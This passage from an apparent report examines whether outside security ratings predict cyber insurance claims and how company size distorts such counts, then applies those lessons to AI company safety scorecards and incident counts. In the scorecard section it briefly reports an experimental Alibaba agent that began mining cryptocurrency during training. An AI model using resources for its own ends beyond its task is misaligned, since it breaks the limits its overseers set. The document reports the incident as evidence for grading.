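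Most studies of ratings and claims measure only whether a claim occurred, but insurers also care how much it cost. In NetDiligence's *Annual Cyber Claims Study* (2025), 0.7% of claims from companies with revenue below $2 billion cost at least $5 million, compared with 24% of claims from larger companies. A score could predict the number of claims well but fail to predict the few costly ones that determine whether an insurer makes a profit.

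### Marsh McLennan's comparisons

In 2022, Marsh McLennan, a large insurance broker and consultancy, compared Bitsight's ratings with its own clients' claims. Stone's announcement for Bitsight, *New Study Finds Significant Correlation Between Bitsight Analytics and Cybersecurity Incidents*, gave the sample as 365,000 organisations, which was the number in the ratings file that Bitsight supplied. Only 12,000 of them matched companies that had bought cyber insurance through the broker, according to Marsh McLennan's *Quantifying relationships between cybersecurity performance and likelihood of cybersecurity incidents*.

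Those 12,000 companies supplied almost 16,000 company-years of data from 2018 to 2021, of which 2.35%, or about 370, had an incident. An incident meant a malicious attack that led to a claim or at least a notice to the insurer. Marsh McLennan used each company's rating from the start of the year and counted incidents during that year. It did not give Bitsight access to the claims.

The overall rating and 13 of its component measures had a statistically significant correlation with incidents. Marsh McLennan also reported how much likelier an incident was in each band of ratings:

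| Bitsight rating | Likelihood of an incident, compared with companies rated 750 or higher |
|---|---|
| 700–750 | 1.1 times |
| 650–700 | 1.5 times |
| 500–650 | 3.2 times |
| 300–500 | 4.8 times |

The bottom figure is close to the ratio of five that Bitsight found earlier using public breach records, and this time the ratings clearly preceded the incidents. The table is also more useful to a buyer than a single ratio. A supplier rated 760 is hardly safer than one rated 710, but the risk roughly doubles between the 650–700 band and the one below it. The figure for the lowest band is probably the least certain, because few companies have ratings under 500 and all five bands together had only about 370 incidents.

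The overall rating had the fifth-strongest correlation, behind four of its own components. The strongest was for how quickly companies patch their software. Marsh McLennan explains that Bitsight's formula gave the most predictive components too little weight, and Bitsight planned to use the results when it revised the formula. Woods and Seymour instead report that the overall rating was the best predictor and patching the second best. They cite data from November 2018 to June 2021, so they may have used an earlier version of the analysis.

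Marsh McLennan tested each measure separately and did not adjust for company size or sector. Its parallel study of a rival's ratings, SecurityScorecard's *Reduce cyber risk with the predictive power of security ratings*, suggests that adjusting for size could matter considerably. Among about 12,000 organisations from 2019 to 2021, the incident rate was 1.6% for companies with revenue below $100 million and 9.9% for those above $1 billion. This sixfold difference is larger than the difference between Bitsight's best and worst bands.

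The SecurityScorecard study found seven factors that predicted incidents, and the security of laptops and other devices ranked first. SecurityScorecard describes their predictive power as strong, but the study tested whether each correlation differed reliably from zero. In a sample of 12,000, even a fairly weak correlation can meet that standard. The results also became unstable in smaller groups. Among the 559 companies with revenue between $500 million and $1 billion, no factor's correlation with incidents could be distinguished from chance.

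### Gallagher Re's first study

Gallagher Re is a reinsurance broker, which arranges insurance for insurers, so it sees claims from many of them. In 2022 it built a model to find out what security ratings add to the facts an underwriter already has. Its 2023 paper, *Can scanning technologies predict claims?*, describes the work.

The researchers took policies sold over 18 months and the claims that followed. They added each company's revenue, industry and country, along with 22 scores from Bitsight as they stood when the policy began. They trained the model on 70% of the data and tested it on the other 30%, with no company in both parts. Both parts came from the same period, so the test does not show whether the patterns hold in later periods.

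Revenue and industry predicted claims better than anything Bitsight measured. Many of the 22 scores correlated somewhat with claims when the researchers tested each one alone, but most added nothing once the model included the others, because they largely duplicated one another. The scores that added nothing included those for botnet infections and unexplained network traffic.

Marsh McLennan had found that what appears to be the same traffic measure was significant, and that companies graded below A had 4.2 times the risk. The two results are compatible, because an underwriter who already knows a company's revenue and how quickly it patches may learn little more from its traffic.

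Patching speed was the most useful of Bitsight's scores for predicting claims, followed by open ports. A combination of three measures of website security did better than either. A company's record over a whole year predicted claims better than a snapshot on the day the policy began, perhaps because attackers scan the internet repeatedly and need to find a hole only once.

Gallagher Re then sorted the policies into five equal groups by predicted risk. The worst fifth clearly had more claims, but claim rates hardly differed among the other four. A company with excellent visible security was about as likely to claim as one with decent security. Fraud through hijacked business email was an exception, with higher risk across the worst 60% of policies. These results support refusing or questioning the worst applicants much more strongly than giving the best ones a discount.

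### Five vendors, five opinions

The same study compared five vendors' ratings of the same companies and found that their rankings often differed widely. Gallagher Re plotted only selected companies and published no average, so it is unclear how much the vendors typically disagreed. The study also found that vendors often based their overall scores partly on data with little or no value for predicting claims.

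An insurer could therefore accept or refuse an applicant near its cut-off depending on which vendor it uses. The vendors can't all be ranking the companies correctly by risk of a claim. They may disagree because they attribute different internet addresses to the same company or weight the same faults differently.

A later result suggests that a large part of the problem is how vendors weight their data. In a 2024 study reported in *Scanning the Horizon*, the broker Gallagher Re built models from several vendors' underlying data and facts such as revenue, and most of the models performed reasonably well. The vendors' own scores for the same company still varied widely. An insurer with its own claims records may therefore do better to buy the measurements and choose the weights itself.

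### The 2024 study of 62,000 companies

Gallagher Re called its 2024 study the largest of its kind yet published. It covered more than 62,000 companies in 67 countries and over 1,000 claims above a minimum size. Bitsight supplied the main data but again did not see the claims.

When the model used only scan data, the fifth of companies it ranked riskiest were 3.17 times as likely to have a claim as the fifth it ranked safest. When the model also used revenue, industry, location and the policy's limit, the ratio rose to 6.93. Much of the 6.93 comes from these added facts, which insurers already had. Gallagher Re used the Gini coefficient to test whether scan data improved on predictions made from those facts alone.

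To calculate a Gini coefficient, a researcher ranks the companies from riskiest to safest according to the model, then counts the share of all claims that has appeared by each point in the ranking. With a random ranking, the first 20% of companies would have about 20% of the claims, and with a useful one they would have more. The coefficient measures the model's improvement over a random ranking, across the whole list, as a share of the improvement a perfect ranking would achieve. A random ranking therefore scores 0% and a perfect one scores 100%. When the outcome is whether or not a company had a claim, the Gini coefficient equals the rank-biserial correlation.

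Gallagher Re found, roughly, that the riskiest fifth of companies are 3.17 times as likely to claim as the rest, and that the rest are equally safe. If that were exactly true, the riskiest fifth would make 44% of the claims, the Gini coefficient would be about 25%, and the AUC would be about 62%. Identifying the riskiest fifth is useful to an insurer, but more than half of the claims would still come from companies rated as safe.

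Gallagher Re recalculated each coefficient on many random samples of its data to show the uncertainty. The models with both kinds of information did better than those with either kind alone. This is the best evidence that outside scans improve predictions of insurance claims beyond what other information provides, although Gallagher Re shows the gain in a chart and does not state its size in the text. Gallagher Re's own model had an advantage over the vendors' models because its analysts had reworked the data. The company also sells tools based on that work.

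### What a lower loss ratio is worth

Gallagher Re estimated that insurers could have cut the loss ratio (claims paid as a share of premiums) by 16.35% if they had dropped the riskiest fifth of the companies in the study. If the reduction is proportional, a ratio of 50% would fall to about 42%.

If all companies paid the same premium and had claims of the same size, removing 44% of the claims and 20% of the premiums would have cut the ratio of claims to premiums by about 30%. Gallagher Re estimated a reduction little more than half that size. Perhaps the riskiest companies were larger and already paid higher premiums, or their claims were smaller than average. In either case, comparing how often companies make claims is a poor way to estimate how much money an insurer would save by excluding the riskiest ones.

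An insurer that refuses customers also loses their premiums. In the example with a 50% loss ratio, if the dropped companies had paid a fifth of the premiums, their own loss ratio would have been about 83%. An insurer with low running costs might still make a little money from them, and one with higher costs could raise their premiums or ask them to fix the faults before insuring them.

Differences between insurers are much larger than the estimated saving. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) reports that the gap in loss ratios between the best and worst quartiles of the 20 largest US cyber insurers was 53 percentage points in 2019 and 74 in 2020. Choosing customers well explains some of that gap, but prices, policy terms and luck with a few huge claims also contribute.

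### Which measurements predicted claims

The best technical predictor in the 2024 study was the number of internet addresses a company had, which measures size more than security. Only revenue was a better predictor, and the two had surprisingly little correlation.

Another strong predictor was whether Bitsight's staff had helped to map the company's addresses by hand. At every level of revenue, these companies were more likely to have a claim than companies mapped automatically. Gallagher Re does not explain why. Bitsight may put more effort into companies that many customers ask about, and prominent companies may also attract more attackers. Careful mapping may also find more of a company's machines. Mapping by hand is not a plausible cause of break-ins, so the other predictors may also correlate with claims without causing them.

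The study also found that companies with one particular brand of email filter visible from outside were more likely to file an insurance claim, even though filters are meant to stop attacks. Gallagher Re suspects that a filter visible from outside may be badly configured. The sample included fewer than 100 companies for some brands, so such differences could also be due to chance.

Predictors ranked differently between studies and within one of them. Industry was among the two best predictors in the first study but came twelfth in the main ranking of the second. Patching speed ranked first among Bitsight's ordinary security scores in one chart but thirteenth in another that also included revenue, address counts and the outside services each company used. Gallagher Re explains that when several measurements carry similar information, its method may divide the credit among them. A low rank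 therefore doesn't mean that patching is unimportant, and insurers shouldn't give much weight to the exact order.

The order also changes with attackers' habits. Open ports mattered less in the second study than in the first, and weak security in mobile apps mattered more, which Gallagher Re links to working from home. Among Bitsight's scores, the one for patching speed best predicted ransomware claims, and the one for settings that make a company's email hard to forge best predicted email fraud claims.

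Gallagher Re's next study, in 2025, used ratings from Orpheus Cyber, which assesses companies from an attacker's point of view. Mixides (2025), in *Gallagher Re reveals leaked data as a strong predictor*, reports that the study covered over 47,000 companies and more than 1,000 claims. Companies rated in the riskiest fifth were over twice as likely to make a claim as those in the safest fifth, and over three times as likely to make a ransomware claim. The ratio for all claims seems lower than the previous year's 3.17, but the two studies covered different companies and claims, so this does not show that Orpheus's ratings are worse than Bitsight's.

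The new finding in Poynter, Motwani and Gildea's *Leaked information could be music to the ears of cyber underwriters* was that leaked information, such as employees' passwords for sale on criminal forums, predicted claims and added to what insurers learn from a company's industry and revenue. Such leaks are a plausible cause of break-ins, since a criminal can log in with a stolen password. But the information may also have leaked in an earlier breach, and a company with more employees has more passwords to lose.

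### How insurers use ratings

By June 2023, 32 of the 34 insurers that Gallagher Re looked at had data from outside scans. Only 23 used it in underwriting, 13 used more than one vendor, and using it directly to set prices was rare. The figures were almost the same in November 2022, when Georgiou and colleagues found that 31 of 33 insurers had the data, 23 used it in underwriting and 13 used more than one vendor.

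Some of the obstacles were practical. A scan starts from a company's web address, which many insurers did not record when they sold a policy. Others had old computer systems that could not take in the data. A growing minority of insurers had stopped using the overall score and looked for specific faults instead. They might refuse to insure a company that left remote access to its computers open to the internet, or limit payouts for certain losses.

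Insurers also used scans after selling a policy, to warn customers about newly discovered flaws. Even in the best programmes, fewer than 25% of customers responded actively. Those who did respond complicate research, because when a warning prevents a claim, the scan looks like a false alarm.

Measured, an insurer, was one exception on pricing, offering SecurityScorecard customers lower premiums for good ratings. Such discounts give companies a reason to improve, but Gallagher Re found that the safest 80% are hard to tell apart, which provides little support for discounts for the very best scores.

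The most detailed evidence on how insurers use ratings comes from Dingchen Ning of the University of St. Gallen, whose results appear in Pain and Romanosky's report. Ning studied US policies sold through one of the largest brokers from 2019 to 2022. Companies with worse outside scores or recent incidents were more likely to buy insurance. For 2021 and 2022, Ning could also separate companies that wanted insurance from those that got it. A company's answers to a questionnaire about its own security helped predict whether it got cover. Its outside score did not, and had no meaningful effect on the premium. Insurers controlled their risk mainly by capping how much they would pay, especially for large companies.

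Most insurers used scans in underwriting, but the scores had no detectable effect on who got cover. This may be because insurers reject some companies for one dangerous fault, which a study of overall scores could miss. Ning's data also end in 2022, and practice may have changed since. Even so, Pain and Romanosky concluded in 2026 that insurers struggle to tell risky customers from safe ones.

Insurers had sensible reasons for caution. Ning notes that vendors adjust scores after incidents, which makes old scores hard to test, and that smaller insurers may not have access to them. An insurer also needs several years of claims to learn whether a score predicts losses among its own customers, and the vendor may change the formula in that time.

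### Scans compared with questions about internal controls

A questionnaire can cover things that a scan can't detect, such as backups, staff training and who has administrator rights, but the applicant has an incentive to give flattering answers. Woods and Seymour describe this as a choice between good data on part of a network and poor data on all of it.

Marsh McLennan's *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* tested the second kind of data. The broker matched clients' answers to a security questionnaire with claims and notices from November 2020 to November 2021. For each question, it divided the incident rate among companies that answered "no" by the rate among those that answered "yes".

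Automatically enforcing secure settings on computers and servers, known as hardening, had the highest ratio, at 5.58. Limiting administrator rights on employees' machines came next at 2.92. Requiring a second proof of identity at login, which many insurers insist on, had a ratio of only 1.44 even when companies used it for remote access, administrator accounts and sensitive data. Companies that required it for administrator accounts had slightly more incidents than those that did not.

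An insurer would identify fewer future claims by asking only about hardening than by using outside scans, even though hardening has the higher risk ratio (5.58, compared with 3.17 for scans). This is because 96% of companies said they already did it. The 4% who said "no" would account for only about 19% of incidents, compared with 44% for the riskiest fifth in the scan example. This doesn't show that scans beat questionnaires, since a full questionnaire would do better than one question.

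Marsh McLennan considered each answer in isolation, so the ratios may partly reflect other differences between companies. Patching severe flaws within a week had a ratio of 2.19, but patching critical flaws, which are worse, had a ratio of only 1.57. Patching the less dangerous flaws is unlikely to matter more. Only 24% of companies patched severe flaws that fast, compared with 53% for critical flaws, so the companies that did may be unusually well run in general.

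Marsh's 2025 update, *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control*, reports that companies that rehearse their response to a breach were 13% less likely to have a serious incident. Rehearsals mostly help after a break-in has begun, so they may not directly explain the difference. Marsh suggests that planning encourages better security elsewhere, but it seems at least as likely that careful companies both rehearse and maintain better security.

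The update also found 10% fewer breaches for each extra quarter of a company's computers that had intrusion-detection software, and 9% fewer with login methods that resist phishing. These effects look small beside the 2023 ratios, but they compare companies by how much they use a control, not by whether they have it. How thoroughly a company uses a control seems to matter, and a yes-or-no question can't measure that.

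In the studies Woods and Seymour reviewed, reducing what is exposed to the internet ranked first among security measures and fast patching ranked second. Outside scans can detect much of both. Woods and Seymour warn, however, that researchers study what is easy to measure, and scan data is easy to collect. Most of the evidence also came from companies with something to sell. They are somewhat reassured that the top two measures are routine work for an IT department rather than products. By 2026, both worked at Coalition, a cyber insurer.

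Recent ransomware claims suggest that scans should be most useful for finding remote-access services. Help Net Security's *Ransomware, fraud, and lawsuits drive cyber insurance claims to new peaks*, which uses At-Bay's data, reports that attackers entered through these services in 87% of ransomware claims in 2025. One in three ransomware claims involved a device from one manufacturer, SonicWall. Scans can often find such devices, and insurers can ask about them by name.

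Ning's work suggests that outside scores may predict claims better than the questionnaires insurers rely on, but a company's outside score and its answers probably contain some of the same information. The Marsh McLennan studies described here test ratings and questionnaires separately. Marsh McLennan has ratings, questionnaires and claims for many of its clients, so it could use ratings and questionnaires together in one model to predict claims and measure how much each adds.

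## Company size, exposure and counts of findings

The two best predictors in the largest study of insurance claims were revenue and the number of internet addresses, which are poor measures of how careful a company is. A large company has more machines to break into, more faults for a scanner to find and more attackers, and is probably more likely to notice and report a break-in. Bitsight (2023) also found a higher risk of security events among larger companies.

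A company's exposure is how much opportunity it has for failure, which can be measured by, for example, the number of machines it keeps online. A volume-based metric, such as a raw count of open ports or infected machines, rises with exposure, and so does the number of breaches. The count can therefore predict breaches even if it contains no information about how well the company looks after its machines.

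### Security, threat and exposure as hidden causes

*SoK: Quantifying Cyber Risk* (Woods and Böhme, 2021) proposes a causal model that separates these influences. The model is based on structural equation modelling, a statistical method for studying things that can't be measured directly, such as intelligence. In the model, three hidden causes determine how often a company is compromised: security (how well the company defends itself), threat (how many attackers it faces and how hard they try) and exposure (how much there is to attack).

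Researchers can't directly observe underlying causes such as a company's security or exposure, so they rely on indicators of them. An expired certificate is an indicator of poor security, and headcount is an indicator of exposure. Some indicators have more than one cause. A company may have 400 open ports because it is careless or because it is huge, and a buyer can't tell which from the count alone.

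Woods and Böhme used the model to sort earlier research. They found that in simple correlations, companies that spent more on security or installed updates looked more prone to compromise. Security mattered a good deal in studies that accounted for threat and exposure, especially those that measured security with several indicators instead of one. Several indicators help because each has its own errors, and a company that does badly on all of them is probably careless.

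### A careful large firm and a careless small one

Consider two invented firms. The large one looks after its machines well and the small one does not.

| | Large, careful firm | Small, careless firm |
|---|---|---|
| Machines online | 20,000 | 200 |
| Machines with a known fault | 400 | 40 |
| Share of machines with a fault | 2% | 20% |
| Breaches | One every 5 years | One every 25 years |
| Breaches a year per 10,000 machines | 0.1 | 2 |

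The large firm has five times as many breaches, but each of its machines is 20 times less likely to be breached. If researchers collected data on 100 firms of each kind, they would count about 20 breaches a year among the large, careful firms and four among the small, careless ones. From a simple correlation, they might conclude that care causes breaches. Yet if the large firm were as careless as the small one, its breaches would rise from one every five years to four a year.

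For an insurer, the raw count of faults ranks the two firms correctly and the share of machines with a fault ranks them wrongly, because the firm with 400 faults will make more claims than the firm with 40. For a customer choosing where to store its data, the large firm is 20 times safer if each breach affects one machine and the customer's data sits on one machine. Real breaches often spread across a network, which would shrink that advantage.

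### When better security goes with more attacks

The same reversal appears in real data. *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, by Gandal, Moore and colleagues, analyzes 993 firms that knew of the government's cybersecurity guidance, using an official survey that Israeli businesses had to answer by law. Firms reported which of 20 precautions they took and whether they had needed to handle an attack in the past 12 months. Nearly half had needed to, including over 80% of large firms in risky industries with a big online presence and 20% of small firms with little online presence.

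Gandal and colleagues found that each extra precaution went with a 2.3-percentage-point higher chance of an incident, even after they adjusted for revenue, headcount, industry and internet use. Adjusting for size was not enough to isolate the effect of precautions, because firms often buy security after an attack, and firms that expect attacks buy more of it. The survey also counted failed attempts, so a firm with better monitoring may have had more attempts to report.

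To avoid the timing problem, the researchers needed something that led firms to take precautions earlier but did not otherwise affect attacks. They used whether a firm had fully implemented the government's guidance, which came out in June 2017, well before the incidents in the survey. Using only this difference between firms, they estimated that each extra precaution lowered the chance of an incident by 4.7 percentage points. For the riskiest firms, going from 13 precautions to 18 would cut the chance from 81% to 58%.

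The change of direction is believable, but the size of the benefit is uncertain, and with a p-value of 0.09 the data are also compatible with no effect. The method assumes that firms that followed the guidance were otherwise similar to those that did not, but a firm that works through more than 140 pages of government advice is probably careful in ways that a list of 20 precautions does not cover.

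In *The Impact of Ransomware Attacks on Security Portfolios*, Hajizada, Etgar Itzhaki and colleagues (2026) compared organisations' security products before and after ransomware attacks. They matched 102 American organisations that disclosed attacks in 2019 or 2020 with 102 others of similar size in the same line of business. In 2018, the two groups had almost the same protection. On average, the future victims had security products in 1.87 of 12 categories and the others in 2.01. By 2022, the victims had products in 4.31 categories and the others in 3.59. Anyone who looked only at the 2022 data would find that better-protected organisations were more likely to have had an attack.

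The level of threat a company faces can also hide the effect of its security. Matsukawa's *A Data-Driven View of Cyber Risk Structure* analysed 2,014 customers of the security company Trend Micro during 2025. It counted the months in which each customer's own sensors recorded signs of data theft or disruption. This count had a correlation of 0.545 with the intensity of attacks and only 0.200 with an index of vulnerabilities, faulty settings and services open to the internet. Matsukawa calls this index "exposure", but in Woods and Böhme's terms it is largely an indicator of poor security. Among customers under heavy attack, those with lower scores on the index had about 30% fewer months with such signs.

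The first correlation probably overstates the importance of threat. Matsukawa's measure of attacks depends partly on how many events sensors record, and the customers had between 500 and 10,000 employees. Larger networks usually generate more events of every kind, including those that count as damage.

### What ratings add to size and sector

In *Supply Chain Characteristics as Predictors of Cyber Risk* (2022), Hu, Levi and colleagues measured how much a security rating improves a forecast that already includes a company's size and sector. They used data on all 38,345 health-care, oil and gas, and retail companies in Bitsight's database, over half of which were in health care. Between May 2017 and May 2020, 3.29% of the companies had a recorded breach.

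The researchers built three models, each with more information than the last. They trained the models on 70% of the companies, tested them on the other 30%, and repeated this with 20 random splits.

| Information in the model | AUC | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Sector and number of employees | 76.5% | 76.1%–76.8% |
| The same, plus Bitsight's ratings of the company | 77.8% | 77.3%–78.2% |
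| The same, plus facts about its suppliers | 78.8% | 78.4%–79.3% |

The supplier data included the number of suppliers a company had, the products it bought from them, their Bitsight ratings, and the number of breaches they and their own suppliers had suffered.

Most of the predictive accuracy came from two facts that anyone can look up: a company's headcount and whether it was a health-care provider. In 1,000 comparisons between a breached company and an unbreached one, the first model would rank 765 correctly. Adding ratings would raise that to 778, and adding facts about suppliers would raise it to 788. Headcount and health-care status were still the most important organisational predictors in the full model.

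The gains are unlikely to be due to chance in how the companies were split, because the intervals don't overlap. But the intervals measure only how much results varied between random splits of the same companies, not how the models would do in later years or other industries. The timing is also a little unclear. The ratings run from May 2017 to May 2019, and Hu and colleagues counted suppliers' past breaches up to May 2019. This suggests that the models forecast breaches in the following year, though they don't state this outright in the main text. If earlier breaches counted too, part of the gain could come from the points Bitsight deducts after a breach.

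Whether a 1.3-point gain is useful depends on which companies a buyer needs to tell apart. Hu and colleagues also ranked the companies by each model's predicted risk and counted the breaches among those above a given point in the list. Ratings improved the ranking over most of the list but made no visible difference among the companies ranked riskiest. A bank with time to review only its few riskiest suppliers would have done about as well by picking large health-care companies. An insurer that prices every policy could benefit from the slightly better ranking.

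The first model gives two hospitals of the same size the same forecast, so it can't help a buyer choose between them. A rating may be the only information that buyer has, and 1.3 points could understate its value. Hu and colleagues don't report how well ratings distinguish between companies of the same size and sector, which many buyers most need to know.

The 76.5% figure may also overstate how well size and sector measure risk. US health-care providers must report large breaches, but many other companies don't have to disclose theirs, so a model that uses sector is partly predicting which companies report breaches.

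Some of the supplier data may be another measure of company size. The median company in one comparison had 13 suppliers, but among companies that used the least-connected suppliers the median was 131. When Hu and colleagues listed the ten companies whose predicted risk rose most after they added the ratings and supplier data, all ten had 100 employees or fewer on record, and eight had exactly 100, which looks like a rounded estimate. If a company is much bigger than its recorded headcount, a long list of suppliers would reveal the difference. The researchers accept that their supplier measures may partly reflect how complex a company is.

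### How rating firms adjust for size

Bitsight and SecurityScorecard both adjust their counts of findings for company size. For its diligence measures, Bitsight adds up the severity of all a company's findings and divides by a normalisation factor, so each finding matters less for a larger organisation. SecurityScorecard compares a company with others whose "digital footprint" is about the same size. For each kind of finding, a company gets a zero if it has none and a one if it has the average number for its size.

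Dividing a company's number of faults by its number of machines means assuming that a company with ten times as many machines should have ten times as many faults. Comparing companies of similar size avoids this assumption, but if most large companies are careless, a careless large company will look normal.

An adjustment also needs a suitable measure of size, which can be hard to find. Edwards and colleagues divided botnet infections by the number of employees. This works poorly for telecommunications companies and universities, because their networks also include the computers of customers and students. Some organisations had more infections than employees. The researchers would have preferred to count computers, but knew of no straightforward way to do so from outside an organisation.

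Small organisations can also have extreme rates. Although Edwards and colleagues linked file sharing to botnet infections, they found slightly more shared files per employee in organisations without infections. They suspected that zero infections in a year was too strict a standard for a clean organisation. Size could also explain the result, since one shared file gives a firm of ten people a high rate, and such a firm has few computers to infect. Similarly, many organisations had faults in either all of their encrypted services or none, as expected if many had only one or two services.

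A dispute over web hosting shows how much adjusting for size can matter. In 2013, a report from the security company McAfee ranked the Netherlands third in the world for hosting servers that control botnets. A leading Dutch news organisation called the country a paradise for cybercriminals, and the matter reached parliament. The hosting industry replied that the Netherlands ranked high because it had a lot of servers.

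*Rotten Apples or Bad Harvest?* (Tajalizadehkhoob, Böhme and colleagues, 2017) tested this kind of defence on 45,358 hosting companies worldwide, using a year's records of phishing sites, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. Most of the companies had no phishing sites, and one had 11,455. Four measures of a company's size and type of business explained 84% of the variation in the number of phishing sites: how many internet addresses it had, how many of those addresses hosted websites, how many websites it hosted, and what proportion of those websites were on shared addresses.

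Dividing the number of phishing sites by the number of addresses would have been a poor correction for company size. A company with ten times as many addresses typically had only about 3.3 times as many phishing sites, so division would make it look three times cleaner than a typical smaller company. Many of the companies with the most addresses mainly sold broadband and hosted few websites. The number of addresses alone explained only 22% of the variation in phishing sites.

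The hosting industry therefore had a good point, but the study does not show that hosting companies' own efforts hardly matter. In a closer comparison of 105 pairs of similar companies, those that charged more had less phishing. Higher prices may pay for better security, in which case price partly reflects how careful a company is.

Even a perfect adjustment for company size removes one of the best predictors of failure from the score. A company with an average number of faults for its size gets an average score whether it has ten machines or a million. That is fair if the score is meant to measure how careful a company is. Anyone forecasting breaches or claims has to add size back, and probably sector too, because attackers are more interested in a hospital than in a bakery with the same share of faulty machines.

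### Counts in AI safety scores

A scorecard that gives AI companies credit for each safety document they publish has the same problem. A company that releases 12 models a year can beat one that releases two, and either can double its total by splitting every report in half. The grader could instead calculate what share of the models that needed a document came with one, but would still need a list of questions that each document should answer. Otherwise, a single page would earn as much credit as a thorough report.

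For evaluations (tests of what a model can do or how it behaves), the denominator should be the number of hazards the company ought to have tested for. Otherwise a company that ran 500 tests for rude language and none for help with cyberattacks could score higher than one that ran 20 tests covering every serious danger. Comparing the number of tests with later harm could also mislead, because companies may test most where they expect trouble. Heavily tested models might then cause more harm than others, much as Israeli firms with more precautions reported more attacks.

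A company's openness hurts its score most directly when the score is based on the number of flaws testers find. Suppose one company lets outsiders test its model for 10,000 hours and they find 200 flaws, while another allows 200 hours and its testers find 20. The first company has ten times as many flaws on record, but its testers found two per 100 hours, compared with ten at the second. Grading companies on the raw count would encourage them to keep testers out.

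Dividing by hours may overcorrect, as it did for the hosting companies. Testers find the easy flaws first, so they find fewer per hour as they go on, and the first company's model could look safer than it is. Giving the same testers the same number of hours with each model would be fairer. Graders should also separate unfixed flaws from fixed ones, because a fixed flaw is evidence that the testing worked.

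Reported incidents are harder still, because they depend on three things: how much people use the model, how often it causes harm per use, and how often someone notices the harm and reports it. Dividing by use deals with only the first. In the following invented example, company A makes reporting easy and company B does not:

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 1 billion | 10 million |
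| Harmful incidents per million conversations | 1 | 5 |
| Harmful incidents | 1,000 | 50 |
| Share reported | 50% | 10% |
| Reported incidents | 500 | 5 |
| Reported incidents per million conversations | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Company A looks 100 times worse than company B by raw count. Dividing by the number of conversations makes them look equally safe, although B's model is five times as likely to cause harm in any one conversation. To correct the remaining error, a grader would need to estimate how much harm goes unreported, perhaps by checking a random sample of conversations at both companies. The kind of use also matters, because a million requests for recipes offer less opportunity for harm than a million requests for medical advice.

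The total still matters because A's model caused 20 times as much harm as B's. A regulator trying to prevent the most harm might well start with A, and an insurer should expect more claims from it. But a safety score that predicted those totals might only be identifying the most popular models. A fairer test would, like Hu and colleagues, first forecast incidents from the amount and kind of use, then add the safety score to see whether the forecast improves.

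## What AI company scorecards and model leaderboards measure

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) grades nine AI companies from A+ to F. Seven outside reviewers graded the companies in six domains, which contain 37 indicators in total. The domains are risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks (published rules for handling dangerous models), existential safety (plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities), governance and accountability, and information sharing. Anthropic scored highest with a C+, or 2.66 on a scale where an A is 4.0, and Mistral scored lowest with 0.33.

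### From evidence to a grade

The institute's staff collect evidence from research papers, company policies, news reports, benchmark results and the technical reports that companies publish with their models. They also send each company a survey. They arrange the evidence and survey responses in grading sheets that describe what each company has done on each indicator. For example, one sheet lists whether a company tested if its model could help with biological weapons, how it ran the tests and what it concluded.

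Each reviewer reads the sheets for the domains they know about and gives every company one letter grade per domain, deciding for themselves how much each indicator counts. The institute converts the grades to numbers, averages them across reviewers, and then averages the six domains. Information sharing, with ten indicators, therefore counts as much as existential safety, with four.

The institute rounds scores down to a letter grade, so a small change in score can change the grade. OpenAI's score fell from 2.31 to 2.28 between the last two editions, below the 2.3 needed for a C+. The institute's table lists OpenAI's grade as a C, but the accompanying text still lists it as a C+.

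Reviewers grade against absolute standards, so every company's grade could rise at once, which is impossible with Bitsight's letter grades. But the institute keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether the reviewers agreed on a C or were split between A and F.

The institute can't verify what companies say about themselves and assumes that their official reports are true, which is a serious weakness. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, warns that leading developers are disclosing less and that independent tests don't always confirm what they report.

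### What the 37 indicators ask about

Few of the indicators concern harm that has already happened. The table sorts them by their main subject:

| Main subject | Indicators | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Publications, public statements and commitments | 18 | Safety frameworks, signing voluntary codes, answering the institute's survey |
| Practices and safeguards | 14 | Tests for dangerous capabilities, rewards for finding flaws, watermarks |
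| Model behaviour on benchmarks | 4 | Refusing harmful requests, honesty under pressure |
| Actual incidents and the company's response | 1 | Lawsuits over deaths, leaked data |

Some indicators could go in a different row. Military use, for instance, is partly about harm, because its evidence includes a reported link between Anthropic's model and a strike on a school in Iran. But any reasonable sorting would put at most a handful of indicators in the last row.

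Even the indicators about practices depend heavily on disclosure. A company that tests its models thoroughly and publishes nothing may get the same grade as one that doesn't test. The institute leaves out some important practices, such as how well companies protect their models from theft, because companies rarely reveal them. The reviewers found a gap between what leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI say in public and how their companies behave, and the institute calls stated commitments an unreliable guide to practice. Yet about half of the index's indicators concern publications and statements.

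The incidents indicator is new in this edition. Its evidence includes lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT contributed to deaths, a DeepSeek database that anyone could open without a password, and an experimental Alibaba agent that began mining cryptocurrency during training. If reviewers gave equal weight to all nine indicators in the current harms domain, incidents would make up about 2% of the overall score. They probably gave incidents much more weight, since the institute reports that real harms lowered the scores of companies with strong benchmark results. But the whole domain is only a sixth of the overall score, so a fall from A to F in it would lower a company's overall score by 0.67 points.

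The sheets also don't adjust incident counts for how much each company's products are used, and OpenAI's list is long partly because so many people use ChatGPT. Since incidents lower the grade, comparing today's grades with past incidents would be circular, as it is for security ratings. Incidents lowered grades even before the new indicator. Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, attributes that winter's lower grades for current harms largely to incidents involving ChatGPT.

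Mistral objects that the index penalises companies that release their models' weights, the numbers that let anyone run and modify a model. It told Axios that its customers can build in the safety controls they need (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*). The index counts open weights as a risk, because users can strip out safeguards, but also as a benefit, because users can keep their data private. Mistral has a point about benchmarks, which test its model without any controls a customer might add. But openness doesn't explain why Mistral hasn't published a safety framework, since it could do so without changing how it releases models.

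### Why xAI fell and Meta rose

Between the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) and the summer edition, xAI fell from fourth place to seventh and Meta rose from sixth to fourth.

| Company | Winter 2025 score | Summer 2026 score | Answered winter survey | Answered summer survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | Yes | Yes |
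| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | No | Yes |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | Yes | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | No | No |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | Yes | No |
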